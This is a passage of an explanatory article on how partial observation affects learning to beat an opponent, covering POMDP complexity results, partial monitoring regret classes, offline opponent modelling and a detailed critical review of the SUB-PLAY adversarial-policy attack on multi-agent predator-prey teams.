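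Neither radar scheme accounts for an observer that knows about the masking and could therefore concentrate on goals or budgets near the edge of the set. The drone's trick is more robust. If drones bound for either site always fly due north for the first 5 km, even an observer that knows this learns nothing about the target until the drone turns.

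## How much harder is it to learn to beat an opponent that is only partly observed?

An attacker with a partial view may need only a few times as many attempts to learn how to win as one with a full view, or it may need exponentially more. This depends mainly on whether it gets any sign of progress before an attempt ends. Computing a best response is a separate problem, and it can take impractically long even if the attacker already knows the opponent's policy.

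### Computing a best response to a known opponent

A hunter drone that sees the full state and knows the intruder's fixed policy can plan backwards from the last move. It finds the best action in every state one step before the end, then works back one step at a time. With 10,000 states, five actions and 100 steps, it has to evaluate 5 million combinations, which is little work for a computer. If the hunter can't see the state, it has to plan for sequences of actions and observations instead. With five actions and two possible observations, ten steps can produce 10 billion such sequences.

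*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung et al., 2022) cites a 1987 proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that this planning problem is PSPACE-complete for a single agent and a finite number of steps. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, that no algorithm solves them all in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Even finding the best policy that reacts only to the latest observation is NP-hard.

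A team of attackers that can't share their observations has a harder problem. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for such a team is NEXP-complete, even if all its members want the same thing. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. If the attackers can share everything they see as they see it, they can plan as a single agent.

These results describe the hardest cases as problems grow, so they don't establish whether a particular opponent is hard to beat. Small poker games, for example, have exact solutions. An attacker also rarely needs the best response, since any policy that beats the victim is enough. Some large classes of problem are easier too. Liu, Chung and colleagues report that Golowich and others found a quasi-polynomial planning algorithm for problems in which different beliefs about the state lead to clearly different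 observations. Quasi-polynomial time grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*. For *n* = 1,024, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰²⁴ but still too many for any computer.

The attacker may know only that the victim uses one of several policies, not how likely each one is. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to plan for the worst case when the true model is one of a known list. Suppose a patrol guards one of two gates, the same one every night, and the attacker doesn't know which. An attacker that always starts at the north gate and switches if it meets the guards is guaranteed only nine successes in ten nights. If it chooses the first gate by tossing a coin, it averages 9.5 whichever gate the patrol guards. The paper also proves that this planning problem is a special case of a game against a fully informed opponent that picks the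 model once, at the start.

### Learning without seeing the score

Now suppose the learner doesn't know what its opponent will do and has to find out by playing. It may not even see how well it is doing. For example, a spam filter that deletes a message may never get feedback on whether the message was spam.

Partial monitoring is the theory of this problem. In each of *T* rounds, the learner picks an action and the opponent picks an outcome. Together these determine the learner's loss, but the learner sees only a signal. It knows in advance which loss and which signal belong to each pair of choices. Its regret is its total loss minus the loss it would have had from playing the best single action throughout. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed a proof that every finite game of this kind belongs to one of four classes, according to how fast the regret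 of the best learner grows against the worst opponent:

| Class | Condition | Regret grows like | Value at *T* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always at least as good as the others | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | The learner can compare any two neighbouring actions by playing only those two | √*T* | 100 |
| Hard | To compare some neighbours, it has to play other, worse actions | *T*^(2/3) | 464 |
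| Hopeless | It can't compare some neighbours, whatever it plays | *T* | 10,000 |

Two actions are neighbours if a small change in how often the opponent picks each outcome can change which of them is best. In an easy game, the learner may also use actions whose loss is always a weighted average of the two neighbours' losses. The last column omits constant factors, which depend on the game and can be large.

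Lattimore and Szepesvári's spam filter can belong to any of the four classes. For each message, the filter can answer "spam" or "not spam", with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, but it gets no feedback on either answer. It can also ask the user for the correct label, at a loss of *c*.

- If *c* = 0, the game is trivial, because the filter can always ask.
- If *c* is above 0 but no more than 1/2, the game is easy.
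- If *c* is more than 1/2, the game is hard.
- If the filter can't ask, the game is hopeless. It gets the same signal whatever the spammer does, so it can do no better than toss a coin, and it will be wrong about 5,000 times in 10,000.

A rough calculation shows where the two middle rates come from. Suppose asking carries a loss of *c* = 0.3 and 71% of messages are spam. Answering "spam" every time gives an average loss of 0.29 a message, so asking adds only 0.01. To tell that the share of spam is 71% and not 70%, the filter has to ask about 1/0.01² = 10,000 times, which adds 100 to its total loss. With 10,000 messages, a difference of 0.01 is about the worst case, because a larger difference would take far fewer questions to detect and a smaller one would add little loss even if the filter asked every time.

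If *c* = 0.8, asking is never the best action, since a coin toss has an expected loss of only 0.5. Suppose one answer is better than the other by *g* a message. The filter again needs about 1/*g*² questions to identify the better one, but now each question adds a fixed loss, however small *g* is. If it never identifies the better answer, it loses at most *gT* over *T* messages. The two losses are about equal when *g* = *T*^(−1/3). For 10,000 messages, *g* is then 0.046 and each loss is about 464. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives the same intuition, that getting information adds little loss in easy games and much more in hard ones. To bring the average regret down to 0.01 a round, the learner needs about 10,000 rounds in an easy game and about a million in a hard one.

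According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), the first result on these rates, from 2001, showed only that regret was either linear or at most of order *T*^(3/4), which is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) then named the four classes and proved that there are no others for most games with two outcomes.

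An attacker that can tell whether each attempt succeeded never faces a learning problem in the hard or hopeless class, because it can compare two actions by trying both. If it never finds out whether its attempts succeeded, the problem may be in either class.

### A weakness behind ten correct moves

In partial monitoring, the learner's action doesn't affect later rounds, but many attacks need a series of moves. Suppose an attacker can exploit a victim's weakness only by making ten correct moves in a row, with four choices for each move. After one wrong move, the attacker has to start again.

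If the attacker can see whether each move was right, it can work out a sequence of 10 moves, with four options for each, one move at a time in at most 10 × 4 = 40 tries. If it sees nothing until the end, it has to guess the whole sequence, which could take up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 tries. At one try a minute, the first attacker would need at most 40 minutes and the second up to two years. A simulator that runs 1,000 tries a second could test every sequence in about 17 minutes. For 20 moves, however, the simulator would need up to 35 years, while an attacker that could see its progress would need at most 80 tries.

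Liu, Chung and colleagues describe this kind of lock as the standard example of a problem that takes exponentially many attempts to learn. It needs only two hidden states at each step, "still on course" and "off course". It is hard to learn because both states produce the same observations.

Most real situations are somewhere in between. Suppose a light comes on after each move, green if the attacker is still on course and red if it isn't, but the light is sometimes wrong. The attacker can then repeat a move until it is confident of the answer. The table gives a rough estimate of the tries it needs to be 99.9% sure about each of the 40 possible moves:

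| How often the light is right | *α* | Tries for each move | Tries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 8 | 330 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 85 | 3,400 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 8,600 | 345,000 |
| 50% | 0 | – | up to 1,048,576 |

Even an unreliable signal saves the attacker most of the work. The advantage disappears only when the signal is right so rarely that guessing whole sequences is just as fast.

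### Weakly revealing observations

The number *α* in the table measures how much the observations reveal about the state. If the light is right 60% of the time, it is green with probability 0.6 when the attacker is on course and 0.4 when it isn't. A difference of 1 between two beliefs about the state then becomes a difference of 0.2 in the probability of a green light, so *α* is 0.2. In general, *α* is the smallest factor by which the observation probabilities can multiply the difference between two beliefs. This is the smallest singular value of the matrix that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Liu, Chung and colleagues call a problem weakly revealing if *α* is above zero at every step.

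They prove that a single agent can learn such a problem in a number of attempts that is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and in 1/*α*. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It keeps every model of the world that explains the data so far almost as well as the best-fitting model.
2. Among these, it finds the model and policy that together promise the highest score.
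3. It plays that policy and adds the result to the data.

The agent does well if the model's prediction is right. Otherwise, the new data count as evidence against the model, and the algorithm eventually drops it. Some dependence on 1/*α* is unavoidable, and *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves that the increases in required data from more states, more actions, more observations and a smaller *α* multiply together.

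If there are more states than possible observations, no single observation can distinguish all the states, but a series of *m* observations may. The number of attempts needed to learn can then grow exponentially with *m*, though not with the length of the whole task.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) extends the method to several agents. The agents' combined observations must be weakly revealing, but each agent may see very little by itself. If one algorithm controls all the players and sees what they all see, it can learn an approximate Nash equilibrium in polynomially many games. Its regret grows like √*T*, as in an easy partial monitoring game. A developer who trains a program against copies of itself has this control and information, but someone who attacks another person's program doesn't.

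### What the opponent saw

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin show that an attacker's regret can be exponential if it never finds out what its opponent observed. This holds even when all the agents' observations together identify the state exactly and the opponent plays a fixed policy that the attacker knows.

The example works like a burglary. A burglar starts at random in the east or west wing of a building and passes through a series of rooms. At each step he chooses between two rooms, one of which has a hidden camera. If any camera sees him, the guard waits at the exit of the wing he is in. If none does, the guard goes to the east exit. The burglar knows these rules and always knows where he is, but he doesn't know which rooms have cameras. He can get away only if he starts in the west wing and avoids every camera, and if he is caught, he doesn't find out which camera saw him. This is another combination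 lock, this time because the burglar doesn't know what the guard saw, and with 20 pairs of rooms in the west wing he may have to try about a million routes.

If the burglar could watch the guard's recordings after each attempt, a single walk through the west wing would show him which of the rooms he entered had cameras. Exactly one room in each pair has a camera, so he would then know the safe route. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin prove that replays showing every player's observations and actions bring regret back down to the order of √*T* in any weakly revealing game, however the opponents behave. This helps explain why LIAM, the opponent-modelling method of Papoudakis and colleagues, worked less well without recordings of what the other agents observed.

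The result has two limits. First, it measures regret against the score that the learner could guarantee against the worst opponent. An attacker that wants to exploit a weak opponent wants a higher score than that, and learning to get it can take exponentially long if the opponent keeps changing its policy, even when the state is fully visible. Second, the result requires a single step's observations to be weakly revealing. If the learner needs two steps to identify the state, replays may not help. In a second example, the state becomes clear only after the opponent takes a certain action, which it never does.

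### Opponents that respond to the learner

Ordinary regret can also be misleading if the opponent adapts. Suppose a thief makes a large raid every night, which keeps the guards on alert, and averages 0.1 a night. Small thefts would have earned him 0.05 against alert guards, so large raids seem like the best choice in hindsight. But if he had made only small thefts from the start, the guards would have relaxed and he would have averaged 0.3. Policy regret instead compares the learner's score with what a fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had responded to that policy all along. The thief's policy regret is 0.2 a night.

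*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) studies policy regret in games with a visible state. It notes that in a zero-sum game against an opponent that always plays a best response, keeping policy regret low amounts to learning a Nash equilibrium. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extends the theory to hidden states. It assumes that the opponent's response depends on the learner's last *m* policies and changes only slightly when they change slightly. The learner plays one policy for a long series of games, discards the first *m* − 1 because the opponent is still adjusting, and stops the series early if the results contradict its model. Its policy regret grows like √*T*, and no algorithm can improve on that rate, even if the state is fully visible and the opponent never adapts. Under these assumptions, partial observation slows learning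 by some factor but doesn't change the √*T* rate.

The theorem avoids the problem of the hidden cameras by assuming that any difference in how the world works shows up in the learner's own observations within a certain number of steps. The burglar sees no effect of a camera until he reaches the exit, so that number would have to cover the whole length of the building. If each side has two possible observations, one factor in the paper's measure of complexity is 4 when the learner needs one step and about a million when it needs ten. The regret bound grows with the square root of this measure.

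Most of these guarantees bound only the number of games played, and the computing time may still be exponential. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) achieves quasi-polynomial bounds on both, but its agents have to share some of their information, which opponents have little reason to do. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) still describes efficient learning under partial observation as a central challenge, and studies it in a narrower class of games.

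### Learning from a fixed record of past games

An attacker may have recordings of its opponent's past games but no chance to practise against it. It can train a model to imitate the opponent and then find a best response to the model, but this can fail. *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows how, using a maze in which two players race to reach an exit. The first to arrive wins the number of points marked there, and the other loses the same number. Exits that are further away are worth more. The learner can head for exits worth 1, 16 or 256, and its opponent for exits worth 4 or 64.

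The opponent watches the learner and adapts. If the learner heads for 256, the opponent goes to 64, and if the learner heads for 16, the opponent goes to 4. But the record contains only games in which the learner headed for 256, so the model predicts that the opponent always goes to 64. The best response to the model is to go for 16, which wins 16 points in training but loses 4 against the real opponent.

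Wu and colleagues' method trains the learner against a model of the opponent. The model must match the record where there is data, and elsewhere it plays as well as it can against the learner. In the maze, the learner then takes the safe exit worth 1, which is the best it can do against this opponent. In a second test, the opponent always went to the exit worth 64, and the record included games in which the learner had headed for the exit worth 16. The learner trained with this method went for 16 and won, while a learner that did not use the record took the exit worth 1.

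They also tested the method in larger games, including one in which three predators chase a target. These are the predators' average scores against the real opponent:

| Record of the opponent's play | Trust the model | Ignore the record | Conservative method | Practise against the real opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 games against a random player | 21.3 | 29.7 | 34.6 | 34.3 |
| 100 games against a random player | 25.2 | 29.7 | 33.6 | 34.3 |
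| 100 games against a skilled player | 27.8 | 29.7 | 34.7 | 34.3 |

Trusting the model was worse than having no record, even with 100 games against a skilled player. In simulated football, the conservative method had the highest win rate against 17 of 20 opponents. Against 7 of the 20, learners that trusted the model did worse than those that ignored the record, though many of these differences were small compared with variation between training runs.

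In the chase, the conservative method also beat restricted Nash response, an older method that gives its model the same weight in every situation. Wu and colleagues didn't report a comparison with Johanson and Bowling's later version, which addresses much the same problem.

Both players could see the whole state in all these games, and only the opponent's policy was hidden. A record of a partly observed game is harder to use, because it may not show what the opponent could see. If the opponent in the maze had sometimes lost sight of the learner, it might have gone to 64 in some games and to 4 in others that looked identical in the record.

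## How can an attacker that sees only part of a team be trained to beat it?

An attacker that can practise against a team, but sees only some of its members at any moment, can train a separate policy for each number of members in view and switch between these policies as it plays. Ma and colleagues call this method SUB-PLAY. In two simulated chases, it cut the performance of trained teams to between 52% and 59% of normal. Attackers that never saw their opponents did almost as well as attackers that saw all of them, probably because they learned to run to the edge of the map and stay there, which requires little observation.

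### A chase in which the attacker runs away

In Predator-prey, the simpler of the two test games, a team of predators chases a team of faster prey around a flat map with obstacles. The victims are the predators, which a developer has already trained. The attacker controls the prey and tries to make the hunt fail.

The attacker knows how many predators there are and can play against them many times. Otherwise it has only black-box access, and it can't change the map or tamper with what the predators observe. The predators' policy is fixed, and in the formal model each predator sees the whole state. This makes the predators strong, but it also simplifies the attacker's problem. They react to the true state, so the attacker, unlike the burglar facing hidden cameras, doesn't have to work out what they have seen.

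The prey's view is limited in one of three ways:

- **Uncertainty.** Each predator is invisible to a prey with a fixed probability, as if noise or an obstacle had hidden it. The tests used probabilities of 0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.
- **Distance.** A prey sees only the predators within a set radius, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.0 in the map's units.
- **Region.** Agents inside a certain area are invisible. Ma and colleagues tested this in a second game, World Communication, which has a forest in a random place, food for the prey, and a leader predator that sees everyone and can signal to the others.

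In each case, the program multiplies the prey's inputs by a mask of ones and zeros, so that the entries for a hidden predator become zero. (The paper uses the letter *μ* both for the probability of seeing a predator and for the uncertainty rate, where 0 means that nothing is hidden. The percentages here are always the share hidden.)

### A policy for each number of predators in view

A prey that can see three predators has a different problem from one that can see none, and a single policy has to handle both. SUB-PLAY divides the task into observation-based subgames, one for each number of predators that a prey might see. With *N* predators there are *N* + 1 subgames, because a prey may also see none. Training then works as follows:

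1. Each prey has a separate policy for each subgame, called a subpolicy, and a separate store of experience to train it on.
2. After every step of a practice game, the prey records what it saw, what its team did, what reward it got and what it saw next. The record goes into the store for the number of predators in view.
3. The program also copies the record into some of the other stores, with probabilities set by a formula.
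4. When a store has collected enough records, the learning algorithm uses them to update the matching subpolicy.
5. The program tests the updated subpolicy and keeps it only if it beats the best one so far for that subgame.

During an attack, each prey counts the predators it can see and follows the matching subpolicy. Two prey on the same team may therefore use different subpolicies at the same time, and a prey may switch subpolicies at every step.

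The tests in step 5 measure the catch rate, which is the share of games in which the predators catch the prey, and the collision frequency, which is the average number of collisions per game. The program then takes their harmonic mean. For a catch rate of 0.6 and three collisions per game, this is 2 × 0.6 × 3 / (0.6 + 3) = 1.0. The attacker wants this number as low as possible.

An attacker can use one subgame for each range of visible predators, rather than one for each exact number. Against eight predators, for instance, it could use three subgames instead of nine, for 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 predators in view.

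### Why rare subgames need borrowed experience

Suppose a prey sees each of three predators with probability 0.75, independently of the others. The chance that it sees exactly *k* of them is the number of ways to choose *k* predators out of three, times 0.75ᵏ × 0.25³⁻ᵏ. The prey sees none of them in only 0.25³, or about 1.6%, of steps.

Ma and colleagues' attackers typically settled on a policy after about 20,000 steps, and the learning algorithm used 512 records for each update. These figures give a rough idea of how much experience each subpolicy would get:

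| Predators in view | Share of steps | Own records after 20,000 steps | Records including copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 313 | 12,700 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 2,813 | 13,800 |
| 2 | 0.422 | 8,438 | 14,200 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 8,438 | 13,500 |

Without copying, the subpolicy for a prey that sees nobody wouldn't have enough records for even one update. The measured frequencies can be just as uneven. In one case, the four subgames took up 4%, 8%, 24% and 65% of the time.

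The last column follows from the copying formula, which Ma and colleagues write as two cases. Combined into one, the probability of copying a record from the subgame with *j* predators in view to the subgame with *k* is

min(1, (max(0, *λ* − *fₖ*) + *σ*)^(|*j* − *k*| / √(*N* + 1)))

Here *fₖ* is the frequency of the subgame that receives the copy, *σ* is the standard deviation of all the frequencies, and *λ* is a constant, which they set to 0.5. In the example, *σ* is 0.177 and √(*N* + 1) is 2. A record made with three predators in view is copied to the rarest subgame with probability

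(0.5 − 0.016 + 0.177)^(3/2) ≈ 0.54

and a record made with no predators in view is copied in the opposite direction with probability

(0.5 − 0.422 + 0.177)^(3/2) ≈ 0.13

Rare subgames therefore receive more copies than common ones. They also receive more from similar subgames than from distant ones, so a record made with one predator in view has an 81% chance of reaching the store for none. (The paper says that copying should decrease as the frequencies become more uneven, but its formula makes copying increase. The formula makes more sense, because uneven frequencies leave some subgames short of data.)

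Copying makes the four stores almost equally full, but only about 2.5% of the records in the store for a prey that sees nobody come from moments when the prey saw nobody. The subpolicy trained on that store therefore learns mostly from situations that are similar to its own but not the same.

To use the formula, the attacker has to estimate the frequencies. It can calculate them as above, count them over 1,000 games before training, or keep a running average during training. The calculation worked best under the uncertainty limit, and the running average worked best under the other two limits, where the frequencies may shift. Under the distance limit, for example, the share of time that a prey saw no predators rose from 3% to 14% during training, while the share that it saw all three fell from 57% to 35%. The prey had presumably learned to keep away from the predators.

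### How well the attack worked

Ma and colleagues tested one, two or three prey against three predators, and two or four prey against two predators. They used the learning algorithms DDPG, in which each agent learns by itself, and MADDPG, which trains the team centrally. The baseline was a prey that moves in a straight line at constant speed and changes direction at random after a collision.

They also compared SUB-PLAY with Victim-play, a method that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. Victim-play trains an attacker against a fixed victim too, but with a single policy for all situations. The average results were:

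| Limit on the prey's view | Victims' performance, as a share of the baseline | How much more SUB-PLAY reduced it than Victim-play did |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 51.98% | 32% |
| Distance | 55.71% | 27% |
| Region | 59.07% | 50% |

The last column compares SUB-PLAY's reduction with Victim-play's. Under the uncertainty limit, SUB-PLAY reduced the victims' performance by 48% of the baseline, which is 32% more than Victim-play did. Victim-play's reduction would therefore be about 36%, leaving the victims at roughly 64% of the baseline.

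In one setting, three predators trained with MADDPG caught two baseline prey in 90% of games and collided with them 12.6 times a game. Against SUB-PLAY prey that saw each predator 75% of the time, the catch rate fell to 58% and collisions fell to 3.1 a game.

The attack was also quick to train, taking 46 minutes on average with MADDPG, compared with 32 hours for the predators. SUB-PLAY took about twice as long as Victim-play because it has several subpolicies to train.

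Two stronger versions of Victim-play came closer to matching SUB-PLAY, but both relied on access that a black-box attacker would not normally have. One could see the victims' rewards, and the other practised against six versions of the victims saved during their training. SUB-PLAY still had the lowest catch rate in 65 of 100 settings.

These percentages compare SUB-PLAY with prey that make no attempt to escape. They don't measure exploitability, because nobody has calculated the value of the game. Part of the effect may come from playing the prey's role competently, so a well-trained prey that had never met these predators would be a better comparison. Ma and colleagues trained pairs of prey by self-play, against predators that were learning at the same time, and then tested them against three MADDPG victims. In Predator-prey, the victims caught them in 92% to 94% of games, about as often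 as the baseline prey, so this result doesn't show how well competent prey would do against unfamiliar predators. In the forest game, the victims caught them in 70% of games, compared with 84% for the baseline prey and 49% for SUB-PLAY prey. Competent play may therefore account for part of the attack's effect in that game.

### Which parts of the method matter

Ma and colleagues also tested SUB-PLAY with some of its parts removed, using two prey, three predators and MADDPG. These are the catch rates, so lower numbers are better for the attacker:

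| Method | 25% hidden | 50% hidden | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2.0 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim-play | 0.782 | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.670 | 0.718 |
| Subgames only | 0.830 | 0.759 | 0.765 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| Subgames and copying | 0.617 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.672 | 0.688 |
| Subgames and keeping the best | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.735 | 0.677 | 0.561 |
| All three | 0.579 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.589 | 0.489 |

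When Ma and colleagues only divided the task into subgames, the attack got worse in all five cases. They attribute this to a lack of data for the rare subgames, and copying did help most under the uncertainty limit. Another possible cause is that the subgames aren't really separate games. With three predators and a visibility of 0.75, the number in view changes from one step to the next about 62% of the time if visibility is random at each step. Each subpolicy is therefore trained on actions whose consequences mostly appear in another subgame, and it has little information about that subgame until it receives copies.

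The table has no row for Victim-play with the best policy kept, so it doesn't show whether an attacker needs subgames at all. Some of the paper's other results help to answer this. If a prey always sees every predator, only one subgame ever occurs, and the same is true if it never sees any. Subgames and copying then have no effect, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, and SUB-PLAY amounts to Victim-play with the best policy kept. Averaged over the five team sizes and both algorithms, SUB-PLAY's advantage in catch rate under the uncertainty limit was:

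| Share hidden | SUB-PLAY's advantage over Victim-play |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 |
| 25% | 0.108 |
| 50% | 0.077 |
| 75% | 0.081 |
| 100% | 0.088 |

The advantage was about the same size whether or not subgames could help. So keeping the best policy may explain most of SUB-PLAY's average improvement under this limit, although copying clearly helped in the previous table's setting.

Another test varied the number of subgames. With two prey, three predators and MADDPG, the averages over the four viewing distances were:

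| Subgames | Catch rate | Collisions per game | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.736 | 6.3 | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 0.641 | 3.7 | 25 minutes |
| 3 | 0.611 | 3.5 | 34 minutes |
| 4 | 0.593 | 3.3 | 43 minutes |

Ma and colleagues conclude that adding subgames helps, but by less each time. But the large drop between one and two subgames is misleading. The figures for one subgame are identical to the averages for Victim-play, so moving to two subgames also adds copying and keeping the best policy. Going from two subgames to four lowered the catch rate by 0.048 and took 71% more training time.

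### Predators that follow a simple rule

The same prey did worse than the baseline prey against predators that follow a simple fixed rule instead of a learned policy. These predators caught the baseline prey in 26% of games and the SUB-PLAY prey that had trained with a quarter of their view hidden in 31%. In the forest game, the catch rate was 30% for the baseline prey and 44% for the SUB-PLAY prey. But the SUB-PLAY prey had fewer collisions in four of the five settings tested, because they got away quickly after being caught.

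Ma and colleagues explain that the SUB-PLAY prey always move at top speed, so they run into predators more often, and can no longer dodge nearby predators. These prey are specialized against one kind of victim, much like the attack programs that beat superhuman Go programs but lose to ordinary amateurs. Ma and colleagues also found that activity inside the trained predators' networks was very different against SUB-PLAY prey than against normal prey. This fits the idea that the attack puts the predators in situations they rarely met in training, although the difference in activity alone doesn't prove that it caused them to fail.

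### Seeing everything hardly helped

Since hiding predators from the prey takes information away, the catch rate should rise as more of the view is hidden. It hardly did:

| Share hidden | SUB-PLAY, one setting | Victim-play, one setting | SUB-PLAY, average of ten | Victim-play, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.626 | 0.914 | 0.481 | 0.569 |
| 25% | 0.579 | 0.783 | 0.452 | 0.560 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.727 | 0.492 | 0.569 |
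| 75% | 0.591 | 0.627 | 0.489 | 0.570 |
| 100% | 0.638 | 0.665 | 0.501 | 0.589 |

The single setting is two prey against three predators, with MADDPG. The averages cover all five team sizes and both algorithms.

In the single setting, SUB-PLAY prey that saw nothing of the predators were caught only slightly more often than prey that saw everything, and prey with a quarter of their view hidden did better than either. Over the ten settings, the average difference in catch rate between seeing everything and seeing nothing was 0.020, about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence that the missing information had a small effect. Blind prey also averaged 2.24 collisions a game, compared with 1.98 for prey that saw everything. Under the distance limit, prey that could see four times as far did no better, with an average catch rate of 0.518 at a radius of 2.0 and 0.504 at a radius of 0.5.

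Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The three ways of estimating the subgame frequencies should give the same catch rate when only one subgame occurs, but in the single setting the rates ranged from 0.606 to 0.626 with nothing hidden and from 0.638 to 0.687 with everything hidden. With DDPG, the ranges were 0.489 to 0.571 and 0.543 to 0.592. If the training was the same, chance alone can produce differences of 0.02 to 0.08, so the gap between 0.626 and 0.579 may also be due to chance.

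A training run can also fail outright. In Petran and Edelkamp's foraging games, a standard learner had failed runs in three of the four configurations they tried with one training method. Such a failure might explain why Victim-play had a catch rate of 0.914 when it could see everything. In two-against-two games with MADDPG, the pattern was reversed, and Victim-play's catch rate rose from 0.549 with nothing hidden to 0.810 with everything hidden.

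In theory, the true gap can't be negative, because prey with a full view could hide a quarter of it from themselves at random and use the policy that scored 0.579. The lowest possible catch rate with a full view is therefore 0.579 or lower, but training with a full view didn't find a policy that achieves it. The best policy for blind prey may also be better than the one that scored 0.638. Since neither the full-view result nor the blind result comes from a best response, the difference of 0.012 between them is a poor measure of how much the missing information is worth.

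### Why did sight make so little difference?

Ma and colleagues suggest that hiding a little of the attacker's view makes training easier by simplifying the input. They propose that attackers might deliberately mask part of their own input to speed up early training in complex games. Masking requires no extra access, unlike practising against a series of earlier versions of the victim.

But the mask leaves the input the same length and replaces some numbers with zeros at random, which could just as easily make learning harder. The input is simplest when everything is hidden, and SUB-PLAY did worst in that case on average. The comparison also changes the method along with the view, since SUB-PLAY uses one subpolicy when nothing is hidden and four when a quarter is hidden. Victim-play uses a single policy throughout, so it gives a cleaner test. Hiding a quarter of the view lowered its catch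 rate in only four of the ten settings, and by just 0.009 on average. A better test of deliberate masking would hide part of the view early in training, then restore it.

Ma and colleagues explain how blind prey can succeed by pointing out that the prey still receive rewards. During training, the prey learn from these rewards which ways of moving lead to fewer catches, even if they never see what caught them. The rewards carry information about the predators' policy, averaged over many games, but not about where the predators are now, and the trained prey don't use rewards at all. Rewards can therefore explain how blind prey learn a good routine, but not why that routine is almost as good as any that sighted prey learned.

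The prey's tactics are a better explanation. In Predator-prey, they usually scatter to the edges of the map at top speed, then stay there and try to slip past any predators and obstacles. In the forest game, they ignore both the forest and the food, even though food earns them a reward. Because prey are faster than predators, they can reach the edge without knowing where the predators are. They need to see the predators only to dodge them once there, and the test against rule-following predators suggests that they are bad at that anyway. The prey also don't need to infer a predator's goal, which is to catch them. Petran and Edelkamp found that inferring an opponent's goal gave no clear advantage when the opponent was reacting to the learner.

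In the two-gate game, by contrast, seeing the deployment helps the attacker a lot, because the best gate depends on where the guard is. If the best action is nearly the same wherever the opponents are, the information gap must be small.

One could test this explanation by training prey with a full view and then feeding them predator positions recorded in a different game. If the catch rate stayed the same, the prey weren't using what they saw. Ma and colleagues ran a similar test, hiding a different share of the view than in training. Policies trained with 25%, 50% or 75% hidden transferred well to one another, but those trained with nothing or everything hidden transferred less well. That may mean the fully sighted prey relied on their view, or that their other subpolicies were never properly trained because the situations they were for never came up.

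### How far the result extends

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two games, because few environments combine competing teams with partial observation. Both are simple two-dimensional chases from the same collection, and in both the attacker is the side that runs away. In these games, an attacker with a partial view, or even none, can seriously disrupt a trained team, but this doesn't establish that hiding information generally makes little difference. An attacker that had to find an unguarded target, for example, might do far worse if it could see nothing.

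The prey also had no memory, because their policies were small networks that reacted only to the current observation. If each predator is hidden 25% of the time, independently at every step, a prey has only a 1.6% chance of missing a given predator three steps in a row. A prey that remembered recent sightings would therefore almost always know roughly where every predator was. Memory could make the gap even smaller at this level of uncertainty, but it could also make the gap larger at the extremes, if prey that saw everything used several steps to predict the predators' movements.

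Other work confirms that hiding part of the state doesn't necessarily make a task depend on it. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained cooperative teams with and without memory in 37 common test scenarios. Memory significantly improved the score in only 43% of them. In the rest, agents could generally do just as well by reacting to what they currently saw. The paper also cites an earlier finding that many maps in a popular StarCraft test can be solved without using local observations, much as a prey can run for the edge without looking.

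However, memory helped in all three tasks that Tessera and colleagues took from the collection containing Predator-prey. It helped most in a game where one agent knows the goal and has to guide another using a narrow message channel, and much less in a game where each agent was constantly told the other's goal. These tasks were cooperative, so they don't show whether memory would help the prey, but they do show that games with very similar graphics and physics can differ greatly in how much hidden information matters.

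SUB-PLAY appears to have no published replication as of October 2026, and later attacks mostly assume different access. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single attacker sees its victim's observations as well as its own. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) uses the full state to decide which team member to mislead, then alters what that member observes. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tamper with observations, which SUB-PLAY doesn't allow.

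*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to SUB-PLAY because it attacks through the actions of other agents in the environment, in this case neutral ones. It criticises attacks that take control of a team member, because the team may fail simply from losing that member's help. In its experiments, making one team member act at random sharply raised the failure rate. SUB-PLAY avoids this problem because its attacker never controls a predator.

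## What is it worth to see an opponent's hidden cards or pieces?

Seeing an opponent's cards can be worth nothing if the opponent plays perfectly, and a great deal if it makes mistakes. Programs have beaten top human players at poker, Stratego and fog-of-war chess, but neither side could see the other's hidden cards or pieces, so these victories don't show how much that information was worth.

### A coin that only one player can see

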